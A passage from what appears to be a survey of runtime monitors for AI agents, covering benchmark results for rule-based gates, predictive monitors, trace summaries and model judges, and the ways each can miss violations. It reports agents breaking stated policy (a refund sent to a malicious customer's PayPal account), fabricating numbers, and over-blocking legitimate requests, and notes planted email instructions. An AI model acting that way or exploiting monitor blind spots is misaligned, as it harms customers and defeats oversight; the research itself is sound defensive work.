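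*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) looks for one serious kind of violation, committing to an action prematurely. A rule-based check found it in 60 of 540 tau2-bench runs (11.1%) by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 58 of the 60 were in the airline domain. People confirmed 11 of these cases. Language-model judges about as strong as GPT-4.1 let 9 to 11 of these 11 confirmed violations pass.

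*AgentLTL* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a compliance score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules).

In one of its tasks, the weights add up to 46.5. An agent that breaks a rule about the overall order of calls (weight 4) and one about the order of two particular calls (weight 3) scores 1 − 7/46.5, or about 0.85.

The traces come from seven open-weight models, most of them released in 2026, which makes them the newest in any of these experiments. Each model ran 360 times without interference, and a program then scored the finished traces:

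| Model | Compliance score | Correct answers | Overall order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% | 68.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 82.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 32.5% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 55.6% | 11.9% |

How often a model answers correctly is not a good predictor of how well it follows the rules, or vice versa. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always gave the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed order, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the rules fairly well but was wrong more often than right.

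Low scores for order don't necessarily mean dangerous behaviour. The tools in this benchmark do simple arithmetic and have no side effects, and the rules come from a single model solution. Some violations occurred because a model issued several calls at once, which is harmless when the calls don't affect each other. At the refund desk, however, paying before the approval arrives could cause harm. An agent can also offset one violation by obeying many other rules, so it could send a refund to a stranger and still score above 0.9. A shop could use such a score to compare models, but its gate needs a separate verdict on each rule.

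## Live experiments: monitors that run beside a working agent

In a live experiment the monitor and the agent run together, so researchers can measure whether the agent recovers from a block, how many tasks it still finishes and how much time the checks add. A replay can't measure these. But the results are for one model on one set of tasks, and another model may react differently to the same block.

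### Enforcing a written procedure

SOPBench, a benchmark on standard operating procedures, has seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a library and a hotel. Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent live on 40 tasks from each domain, with gemini-2.5-flash as the agent. The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action isn't completed.

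| Condition | Mean success | Mean safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | (1.96 s in total) |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The 32% is a weak baseline because that agent isn't given the rules. Putting the procedure in the prompt is the more realistic alternative. It comes close to ContrAgent on safety, but the agent then refuses many requests that the procedure allows. The judging model blocked even more legitimate work.

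When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message that names the rule and, where possible, the next step, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. It doesn't lengthen the prompt. In six of the seven domains, the success rate was exactly the same as without the monitor. In healthcare it fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after getting the message, although it was free to, and a replay could not have shown this.

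The checks account for little of the extra 0.135 seconds. A check against 38 to 65 contracts took a median of 0.097 milliseconds, so it would take about 1,400 of them to add up to that delay. Most of the delay probably comes from the additional model turns after a block.

The averages hide a strong effect of the number of constraints in a task's procedure. Each cell gives success, then safety, in percent:

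| Constraints | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 93 / 79 | 82 / 44 | 84 / 29 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 73 / 83 | 48 / 90 | 18 / 84 |
| Second model judges each call | 68 / 100 | 26 / 98 | 12 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
| ContrAgent | 78 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

With one or two constraints, the prompt worked better because it was just as safe and the agent completed more tasks. With three or more, ContrAgent did better, and with ten or more the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found a related weakness when they asked language models to check between 1 and 20 rules on a synthetic trace. Accuracy fell as the number of rules grew, although for the strongest models this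 happened only with complex rules.

Prompting also depends on the agent's ability to follow a long prompt. With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. But ContrAgent can't make up for a weak agent's lack of skill, and its success fell from 90% to 68%.

There are two reasons not to expect 98% safety elsewhere. First, a program can compile SOPBench's structured procedures into contracts, whereas most companies have procedures only in prose. Second, the figure is hard to reconcile with a replay of the same contracts over recorded SOPBench traces, in which the monitor caught 54.7% of the unsafe traces by gemini-2.5-flash. At that catch rate, the monitor would have raised the agent's safety from 32% to about 69%. The recorded violations may have been subtler than those of an agent that didn't know the rules, but that is a guess.

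### Checking while the model writes its call

ContrAgent waits until the model has proposed a complete call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, build the check into generation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Their system, Agent-C, uses these probabilities to steer the model away from a forbidden call:

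1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace, and a solver checks whether the extended trace satisfies the rules.
4. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name and lets the model try again.

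After a set number of failed attempts, the model gets an error message instead.

Rules can also refer to the tools' databases. In one test, a malicious customer asked the agent to send a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it, even though its prompt contained the rule against doing so. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and ruled out the call, and the agent then refused and passed the case to a person. The payment method might not have appeared in the conversation, so a monitor that reads only the trace could have missed the violation.

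Agent-C needs token probabilities to return to an earlier point in a call, and commercial providers don't give full access to them. For closed models, Kamath and colleagues therefore use a version that discards the whole call and prompts the model again with the entire input. This version enforces the same rules but uses more tokens. The results below are from the retail and airline tasks in tau-bench. *Conformance* measures how well the agent follows the policy, and *utility* counts tasks completed without breaking the policy.

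| Agent | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

The gain was larger for open-weight models, whose average conformance was 37.8% without a guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard (which uses a language model as the judge), 82.3% with the rule-based AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-32B's utility was 25.5% without a guard, 9.6% with DynaGuard, 37.4% with AgentSpec, and 53.3% with Agent-C.

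The 100% conformance is guaranteed by the design, because the system releases only calls that its rules allow. The more informative result is that utility rose, since blocking could easily have left many tasks unfinished, as it did with the judging model on SOPBench. Part of the increase comes from the definition of utility, which excludes tasks that the agent completes by breaking the policy.

Agent-C can't always enforce response rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the model tries to stop with a file still open, Agent-C can end the session with an error status but can't make the model close the file. Its memory use is also unbounded, because the solver works on a formula that covers the whole trace, whereas ContrAgent keeps only the conditions that later events must still satisfy.

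### Two monitors on one agent

No single monitor suits every rule. Ferrando tested this with his system AgenticRV on the agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. He combined two monitors:

- a temporal monitor, which requires a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before a repair, and relies on a flag to tell it whether a report contains a secret;
- a report monitor, which reads the text and destination of each outgoing report but has no memory of approvals.

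A script chose the actions, so no language model took part. The test therefore checked the gate rather than an agent, but the correct answer to every request was known in advance. The seven runs contained 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
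| Report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Without the report monitor, one report went to a forbidden destination, and another leaked a secret because its flag wrongly marked it as harmless. Without the temporal monitor, one repair went ahead with no approval and another with an approval that was too old. In each case, the remaining monitor lacked the information to detect the violations.

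Another test spread the evidence over two systems. Approvals happened inside the agent's own workflow, while reports went out through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. With events from both systems and separate records for each incident, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Ferrando then filtered out information the rule needed, in two ways. Without the incident identifiers, the monitors accepted an approval for incident A as permission to send a report about incident B. Without the workflow events, they blocked both safe reports because they never received the approvals.

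The overhead was small. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor and 1.17 milliseconds with eight, though these monitors returned an answer immediately and a real one would add its own computing time. Ferrando also ran the system with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in four single runs. The model finished the safe task, and the gate blocked the unsafe step in each of the other three. These runs show that the parts work together, but four are too few to estimate an error rate.

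### Blocked attempts and completed effects

Some of the scripted runs continued after a block, which tests whether the gate recovers. AgenticRV's gate should recover because it checks each request against completed effects and ignores earlier blocked attempts. In the experiment, the gate blocked a report with a secret and then allowed a public one. The blocked report appeared in the audit history but not in the separate record of effects. ContrAgent gets a similar result by removing a rejected call from the trace it monitors. A monitor that stays violated permanently is still useful if the shop wants to abandon the whole task after one bad attempt.

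The scripted runs met all four assumptions of Ferrando's proof that blocking keeps completed effects within the rule, but a real deployment may not. Somebody may forget to connect a tool to the gate, or a filter may drop an approval's incident number, so that the gate accepts a request it should reject. The harness may also release a call whenever the monitor takes too long to respond, which some teams may prefer so that a slow monitor doesn't stop the agent. The proof also doesn't cover a gate that replaces a bad call with a different one, unless something checks the replacement too.

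### Forecasting a violation

All these gates act at the forbidden call. A predictive monitor tries to warn earlier by estimating how likely a violation is. Suppose recorded runs show that an agent waiting for approval of a refund does one of three things at each step:

- it keeps waiting, with probability 0.7;
- it gets the approval, with probability 0.2, after which nothing can go wrong;
- it pays without approval, with probability 0.1.

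If p is the probability that the agent ever pays without approval, then

p = 0.1 + 0.7 · p,

because an agent that keeps waiting is in the same position again. This gives p = 1/3. The probability of a violation within the next three steps is 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.7² · 0.1, or about 22%.

An exact monitor reports "open" here because the agent may still get its approval. A bad prefix has no good continuation, whatever the agent or the probabilities. A forecast of a one-third chance of violation depends on how this agent usually behaves, and it drops to zero if the approval arrives. Even if the forecast is perfectly accurate, a gate that stopped every agent in this position would stop two harmless runs for each violation it prevented.

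*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates such probabilities from recorded runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from one state to another, and adds one to the count of every possible move so that moves absent from those runs don't get probability zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In the refund example, where that probability is 2/3, it would intervene with a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.5.

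For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, because the risk of missing the deadline depends on how much time is left. The countdown is a small exact monitor inside the forecast.

The measured lead times come from seven simulated driving scenarios with Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't based on a language model. The false alarm rates come from separate harmless runs.

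| Threshold | Shortest lead | Median lead | Longest lead | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The lead of 38.66 seconds means little, because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every harmless run. Only the threshold of 0.3 is useful among the three, and its median lead of about six seconds could well be enough time to brake. But in one scenario the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check took.

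Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a household agent that uses GPT-4o-mini, where they measured outcomes instead of lead times:

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
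| Warn the agent and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but left nearly nine in ten tasks unfinished. Putting a warning in the prompt kept the agent much more useful, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. A warning can't replace a gate, however, because the agent can ignore it, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

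The probabilities are rough because the team used only 30 traces for each scenario or task. They calculated that they would need at least 185 to be 95% confident that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. More traces won't help if the chosen facts omit something important. For R1, a chain that doesn't record whether an approval still stands would give the same forecast for an agent with an approval as for one without.

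### Sampling the agent's next steps

A predictive monitor can also work without a learned chain. Alamdari and colleagues use the agent's own model to generate several possible continuations, then run an exact monitor on each. The forecast is the share of continuations that break a rule. In their live test, the monitor looked three steps ahead, so it could warn at most three steps early.

The experiments used agents that deliver packages, cook a meal or mix paints in text-based simulations, with 40 runs for each method. When the risk of a violation was too high, the system either generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations, added a reminder of what the rule still required to the prompt, or handed the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction was to follow the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these responses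 lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The best response differed between combinations, so a team would have to test which one suits its own agent. With three responses to choose from, chance may explain some of the smaller improvements.

This method adapts immediately when the agent's model changes, since the samples come from that model. However, ten samples of three steps each take up to 30 additional model calls before a single action. Even then, if the true risk is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten samples contains a violation. The samples also contain no new tool results after the first step. If an attacker has planted instructions in an email that the agent is about to open, the forecast can't reflect them until the agent has read the email.

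## Experiments on what is lost when a trace is shortened

A temporal rule can check that the mailer sent a confirmation, but not that the message was honest. A supervisor may also have questions that don't come from a rule, such as what an agent has been doing for the last three hours. A person or a model has to answer these questions by reading the trace, but long traces often exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Teams therefore shorten the trace, either by keeping a running summary that a program updates at each event or by giving the reader only part of the trace.

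Like a summary, an exact monitor discards most of the trace, but a proof shows that the discarded part can't change its verdict. No such proof is possible for a summary that must answer questions not known in advance. Researchers instead ask questions whose answers they know from the full trace, and count how many a reader gets right from the shortened one. The results may not carry over to other questions, traces or readers.

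### A running summary of a long session

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, built a running summary for coding agents from an append-only log. Their program records how many bytes of the log it has read and continues from there when new entries arrive. It turned 104 megabytes of logs into 16,737 events in 0.4 seconds.

At each event the program updates a compact state, which contains

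- the agent's goal and the calls that are still waiting for a result;
- the files the agent has touched, and counts of turns and tool calls;
- values from tool results, each with its source.

When the store of values reaches its size limit, the program removes old values and keeps only their count and sum for each kind of number. For example, refunds of 20, 50 and 30 euros become "3 refunds, 100 euros". A reader can still work out the average, but not the largest refund or which one came first.

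Later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose the user interrupts the agent while a refund call is waiting for its result. The log doesn't record the interruption, so the program detects it only when the user's next message arrives before the result. The program then writes a new description of the earlier turn and marks the old one as superseded. If the result arrives after that, the program attaches it to the turn that made the call. An exact monitor never withdraws a final verdict, but a summary like this one must be correctable, so anyone who acts on it should know which version they read.

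### Twelve sessions and six questions

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested the summary on 12 of their own working sessions, 112 megabytes in total. They asked for the user's latest request, the number of turns, the most-used tool, the files touched, the last error and any calls without a result. Two language models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, answered from one of three texts: the end of the raw log, a compacted log of the whole session, or the summary. The first two were cut to 100,000 characters. For Sonnet 5 the results were:

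| Text | Score | Input tokens, 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| End of the raw log | 0.48 | 779,000 |
| Compacted log | about 0.62 | 479,000 |
| Summary | 0.87 | 57,000 |

Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 from the summary and about 0.48 from the raw log. The summary used about 14 times fewer input tokens with one model and 15 times fewer with the other.

The raw reading is a weak baseline because its 100,000 characters cover less than 1% of the median session, which is about 11 megabytes. This made questions about the whole session almost impossible to answer. When asked which files were touched, Sonnet 5 scored 0.13 from the raw log and 1.0 from the summary. The raw reading scored 0.83 on the latest request, which is usually near the end of the log. The question about unanswered calls tested very little, because the right answer was "none" in 11 of the 12 sessions.

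More importantly, Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions and the summary together. The summary has a labelled field for each of the six answers, so a program could read them off without a language model. The scores show that a model can find a field in a short text, and that the same facts are hard to recover from a fragment of a long one. They don't show that the summary keeps what a supervisor would want to know. A model asked why the agent deleted a file might answer no better with the summary than without it. The two researchers think only the savings in tokens and cost are likely to carry over, and only where the summary covers what the reader asks.

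The summary covers only the main agent's events, so it also leaves out whatever sub-agents did. For the refund desk, it would omit the approval, the refund and the confirmation.

### When the order matters

In a second experiment, the agent itself worked from the summary. Each task had a chain of up to 120 files. Every file contained a number and the name of the next file, and the agent had to report the sum of all the numbers. At 120 files the results were:

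| What the agent had | Correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and its last five steps | 30 of 30 | $1.59 |
| Full trace, with an instruction to keep notes | 30 of 30 | $0.97 |
| Full trace only | 8 of 30 | $7.13 |

The summary did well because it contained the answer, which was the running total. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp removed the total but left every number visible, the agent got only 4 of 10 runs right. A fifteen-line program that only added up the numbers got all 10 right.

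They then changed the task so that order mattered: the agent had to add the first number, subtract the second, add the third, and so on. The numbers 5 and 3 give 2, while 3 and 5 give −2, although both pairs have a count of 2 and a sum of 8. With 60 files, the agent was right in 3 of 10 runs with the summary and 6 of 10 with the full trace, which is too few runs to rank them. With 120 files, it was wrong in all 10 runs with each. An agent that kept its own notes was still right in 9 of 10, because it could write down the running result.

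The same weakness matters for checking. Here are two traces for one order, and what a summary of counts and sums retains after eviction:

```
trace A                      trace B
approve 17, 60 euros         refund 17, 60 euros
refund 17, 60 euros          approve 17, 60 euros

summary of trace A           summary of trace B
approvals: 1, sum 60         approvals: 1, sum 60
refunds:   1, sum 60         refunds:   1, sum 60
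```

Trace A obeys R1, which requires an approval before each refund, and trace B breaks it. Their summaries are identical, so no reader, however capable, can judge both correctly from the summaries alone. Keeping the one bit that R1 needs would solve this, but someone has to think of the rule before the program evicts the events. An auditor can still find the order of events in the append-only log, but a gate that consults only the summary will treat both traces alike.

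### Mistakes in the bookkeeping

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a count or a sum can go wrong. An early version showed the last 40 of about 61 values without indicating that the rest were missing, so the agent's totals were wrong. Another version merged equal numbers from different files. In one run, the agent reread a file after its value had been evicted, and the total came out 65 too high.

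In five of 30 runs with an earlier version, the summary's total was correct, but the agent then added a number that the total already included. After each total was labeled with the last file it included, all five runs succeeded, and a repeat of the full set got 29 of 30 right. A shop that shows its agent "2 refunds in the last hour" would benefit from adding the time of the latest refund counted.

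The most expensive error for a shop may be counting tokens more than once. The agent's software writes one log record for each block of a message and repeats the whole message's token count on every record. If a message uses 10,000 input tokens and consists of a text and two tool calls, the log has three records with 10,000 tokens each, and a program that adds them up gets 30,000. In the session that Pakhomov and Nijkamp used to verify this, the total was 3.49 times the true count. A monitor with a limit of one million tokens would have raised the alarm after about 287,000 were actually used. Unique event identifiers don't help, because the three records are different events. The program has to count tokens once per message identifier.

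### Summaries in words

Many systems let a language model write the running summary as text. The model then has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. For example, an account number in an email looks unimportant until the agent sends money to that account 200 events later.

*TRACE* (2026) compares a fixed-size text memory of this kind, called MAGE, with a method that compresses the whole trace and selects the evidence afterwards. As the context grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, the safety score fell from about 78% to 55% with the running memory, but only from 79% to 76% with the later selection. This was a controlled stress test, and other differences between the two systems may have contributed, but the timing of the selection is a plausible explanation. If it is right, a gate can either rely on a running memory that works less well in long contexts or process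 the earlier events again before each risky action, which the running memory was meant to avoid.

### Comparing events with a process model

Process mining, which analyses business process logs, has measured forgetting more carefully. Its counterpart to monitoring is online conformance checking, which compares each event as it arrives with a model of the process. The events of one run through the process, such as one customer's refund, form a *case*.

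The usual method looks for the run of the model that best matches the events. It counts one mismatch for each event that the model doesn't allow and one for each required step that is missing from the log. For an unfinished case, the checker uses a *prefix-alignment*, which compares the events with the beginning of a run, so steps that may still come don't count as missing.

Suppose the process is lookup, approve, refund, confirm, and the agent pays too early:

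```
events so far: lookup, refund
   "an approval is missing"         cost 1
   "the refund is out of place"     cost 1

next event: approve
   "an approval is missing", and this one is extra     cost 2
   "the refund is out of place", and this one fits     cost 1
```

After two events, both explanations are equally good. The approval then fits the second better. A checker that still has all the events switches to it and reports a cost of 1. If a checker instead chose the first explanation and kept only its position in the process and the cost so far, it can't switch and reports a cost of 2. Both checkers correctly find that the case deviates, but the one that discarded the events overstates the deviation.

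Zaman, Hassani and van Dongen (2021), in *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking*, measured this effect on 13,087 loan applications to a Dutch financial institution, with about 92,000 events. Their checker normally extends the current alignment by one step, and searches for a better one only when an event doesn't fit. They limited how many recent steps it could store for each case, and replaced everything older with the position reached and the cost so far. The comparison was with a checker that had unlimited memory:

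| Limit | Error in the cost | Deviates or not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps per case | small | always correct |
| 3 or 4 steps | close to zero | always correct |
| 5 steps | zero | always correct |

These results are excellent, but the cases average only seven events, so five steps cover most of a typical case. For an agent trace with thousands of events, a suitable limit depends on how far back the checker may have to revise its explanation, which can't be determined from the loan data.

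Zaman and colleagues also capped the number of cases that could store more than one step at between 100 and 500. All other cases kept only their position and cost. The errors were larger, and the checker generally overestimated the deviations, though it still classified nearly all cases correctly. One cause was an ambiguity in the process model, where the same events could lead to two different positions. The checker picked the position closer to the end. If it then discarded the case's history, it counted later events as deviations when they belonged to the other path.

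Deleting a case is worse. If a refund waits a week for approval and the checker has dropped the case, it treats the approval as a new case that starts in the middle and reports a deviation. Storing the case's position and cost prevents this false alarm, but memory grows slowly with the number of cases. *I Will Survive* (Raun and Awad, 2022) lets old cases decay after a set time, and its approximate method was, at the extreme, about a thousand times faster. For finished logs, *A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* (Bogdanov and Cohen, 2024) moves a window along the trace and uses information about the whole trace to reject matches that look good only inside the window. This still found the best alignment in most tests.

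### Whole traces or single spans

Conformance checking needs a process model, which an agent with an open-ended task doesn't have, but a language model can check a trace without one. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models find errors in traces. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces, some from a group of agents that researched questions on the web and others from a single coding agent. The language models had to name each error's type and the span where it occurred.

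The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the research traces and 5% of the time on the coding traces. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces, which averaged over 600,000 tokens. Accuracy tended to fall as traces got longer. These models date from 2025, so the scores are best treated as a starting point.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the test with newer models and compared two ways of reading. In one, the model got the whole trace at once. In the other, it judged each span in a separate prompt, sometimes with neighbouring spans as context, and then answered a few questions about each agent's work as a whole. The table gives the share of reported errors that matched an annotated one, with GPT-5.4 as the reader both times:

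| | Research: right span | Research: span and type | Coding: right span | Coding: span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Span by span | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The whole-trace figures leave out the traces that didn't fit, 6% of the research traces and almost 23% of the coding traces.

This is a large difference for the same model, but it should be read with caution because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, whose method scored higher. Their measure also covers only the errors that a reader reports, so a reader could score 86% and still miss many of the annotated errors. The gap on the coding traces was much smaller, 0.50 against 0.70, on a measure that counts both false reports and missed errors but ignores where the errors occurred. A reader given the whole trace seems to identify what went wrong fairly well but often fails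 to locate it.

Other work favors giving the judge the whole trace. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each step brings a computer-use agent closer to its goals, and after trying several designs it settled on sending the whole trace in one request. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, judges did better with the whole reasoning trace than step by step. I suspect differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A judge can spot a malformed tool call in a single span, but it needs the earlier steps to assess progress towards a goal.

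### Missed facts

A reader can miss a fact because the shortened trace doesn't contain it. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that removes repeated tool results and then trims the longest outputs, starting with the least important steps, until the trace fits a fixed budget. This could remove the evidence of an attack, because attackers plant their instructions in long outputs like these, though trimming is sensible for most web pages and error messages. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses a language model to shorten the trace, and its developers warn that the analysis depends on how good that model is.

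A test that reports only detections can easily miss this kind of loss, so it should always include matching harmless traces too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted four types of fault into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type. None of the faults changed the reply, so the model received the same text as for the correct runs and flagged the same share of those. When the same model was given the steps and told to check each one, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

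Readers also miss facts that are in the trace. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) reports that they become more likely to overlook information in the middle as traces grow. *DeFA* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.7% of failed multi-agent runs. This fell to 17.2% for traces of 33 to 130 steps, and the methods DeFA was compared with did worse.

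In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted ten types of fault into five applications and reduced each trace to one line per span, with its duration, the size of its output, the number of identical calls and a short preview. One fault made an agent repeat the same call at least three times. Although the line included the number of repetitions, DeepSeek-v4-pro listed this fault among its three best guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. A monitor that counts identical calls would easily detect it.

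DeepSeek-v4-pro was about as accurate with the one-line format as with the raw traces, which had about 14 times as many tokens. It named the right fault in 24.8% of cases with the one-line format and 21.6% with the raw traces, while random guessing would give 9%. The format may still lose something important, because the model failed so often on the raw traces that the comparison can't show much about what the short ones lack.

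### Missed links between distant events

Splitting a trace between readers can hide how two events are related, even if every event is read. Suppose a program cuts the refund desk's trace after event 4, so that one reader gets the approval and a second gets the refund. The second reader will either report a refund without approval, which is a false alarm, or assume that the approval came earlier, in which case they would also miss a refund that was never approved.

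*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that cutting a trace at a fixed length can separate a tool call from its result. It proposes cutting only at suitable boundaries, carrying a memory from each piece to the next, and combining the findings at the end. The checker then judges the refund correctly if the memory mentions the approval of order 17. But the memory is a running summary and, as with any summary, it is hard to know in advance what will matter.

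Summarising by level has a similar weakness. In one trace from the test by Madvil and colleagues, an agent looked for two numbers in a video, called a tool repeatedly without success and then made the numbers up. Checking each span separately found the malformed calls and the invented numbers, but not the agent's repetition or its failure to find anything relevant. Questions about the agent's work as a whole identified the repetition and the failed searches, but not the malformed calls. By default, their system marks an agent as failed if any of its spans failed, so at the top level a formatting error counts as much as a fabricated answer.

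In *TRAIL*, failures to handle context, such as an agent ignoring an earlier instruction, were among the hardest errors for models to detect. Nearly all the models scored zero on them. To recognise such a failure, a model has to connect an action with an instruction that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens away.

Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the information needed to recognise a fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues also made a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests, let one through, and the log recorded an ordinary "pass". No model recognised this fault in more than 1 of 25 cases, and adding a fault-free trace for comparison didn't help. The reader would have needed the policy to know that the request was forbidden, so a longer excerpt of the trace would not have helped.

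### Inconsistent judgements

Models often give different verdicts when they read the same trace twice, whereas an exact monitor always gives the same one. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro a second time on the same traces, with it set to vary as little as possible. Its first choice of fault changed in 48% of cases, yet its overall accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. A stable average can therefore hide verdicts that are close to arbitrary for a given trace, which matters for a gate because it acts on individual traces.

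Human annotators are not entirely consistent either. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in *TRAIL* in which an agent made the same malformed call several times. The annotators blamed the tool's span in two steps and the model's span in the next two. A reader that always blamed the model would lose points on the first two, so some of the low scores on exact location may come from inconsistent labels.

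Asking the reader several times and comparing its answers would expose unstable verdicts, although a model can also repeat the same mistake. It also multiplies the number of tokens used. Simple rules can reduce that number by choosing which events a model examines. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this approach and found that it used far fewer tokens than examining every action but detected somewhat fewer harmful runs.

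## Observation: what deployed logs and incident reports show

Researchers chose, labelled or shortened the traces in the experiments so far. Logs and incident reports from real deployments can show how large real traces are, how programs split them up and which events go missing.

Deployed logs and incident reports can't establish a monitor's error rates, because nobody knows the right verdict for most sessions. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 10,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm 40 violations. Then 80% of the alarms were real, but the other 9,950 sessions may contain violations it missed. If the reviewers read 300 of those at random and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged sessions contain a violation. There could still be almost 100 missed violations, in which case the monitor caught fewer than a third of the total.

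### Spans for agents, models and tools

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a widely used open standard for recording what programs do, define how to log an agent's work. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* do the same for model calls. At the refund desk, the spans would have names like these:

| Operation | Span name |
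|---|---|
| An agent starts work | `invoke_agent refunder` |
| An agent calls its model | `chat gpt-4` |
| An agent calls a tool | `execute_tool refund` |

Agents in the same process, agents on a remote service, and whole workflows each have their own span type. An agent span must contain the operation and the model provider, plus the agent's name and a conversation identifier if the harness has them. The text of the messages is optional, so a log may show that the mailer ran but not what it wrote to the customer. No required or recommended field records an approval, so to check R1 the shop has to add one, such as the approval identifier in the twelve-field record by Kekatos and colleagues.

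If the shop does log the messages, the log can grow quickly, because each call's input field holds the whole chat history given to the model. Suppose an agent calls its model 100 times, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the input fields total 5.05 million. A monitor also receives each approval message again with every later call and must count it only once.

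OpenTelemetry's conventions still have the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One of them renamed the field for the model provider. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so two agents at the same company may log the same fact under different names. A monitor that recognises only the new names would miss some events. Counting the spans it doesn't recognise would at least expose the problem.

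### Parents that arrive last

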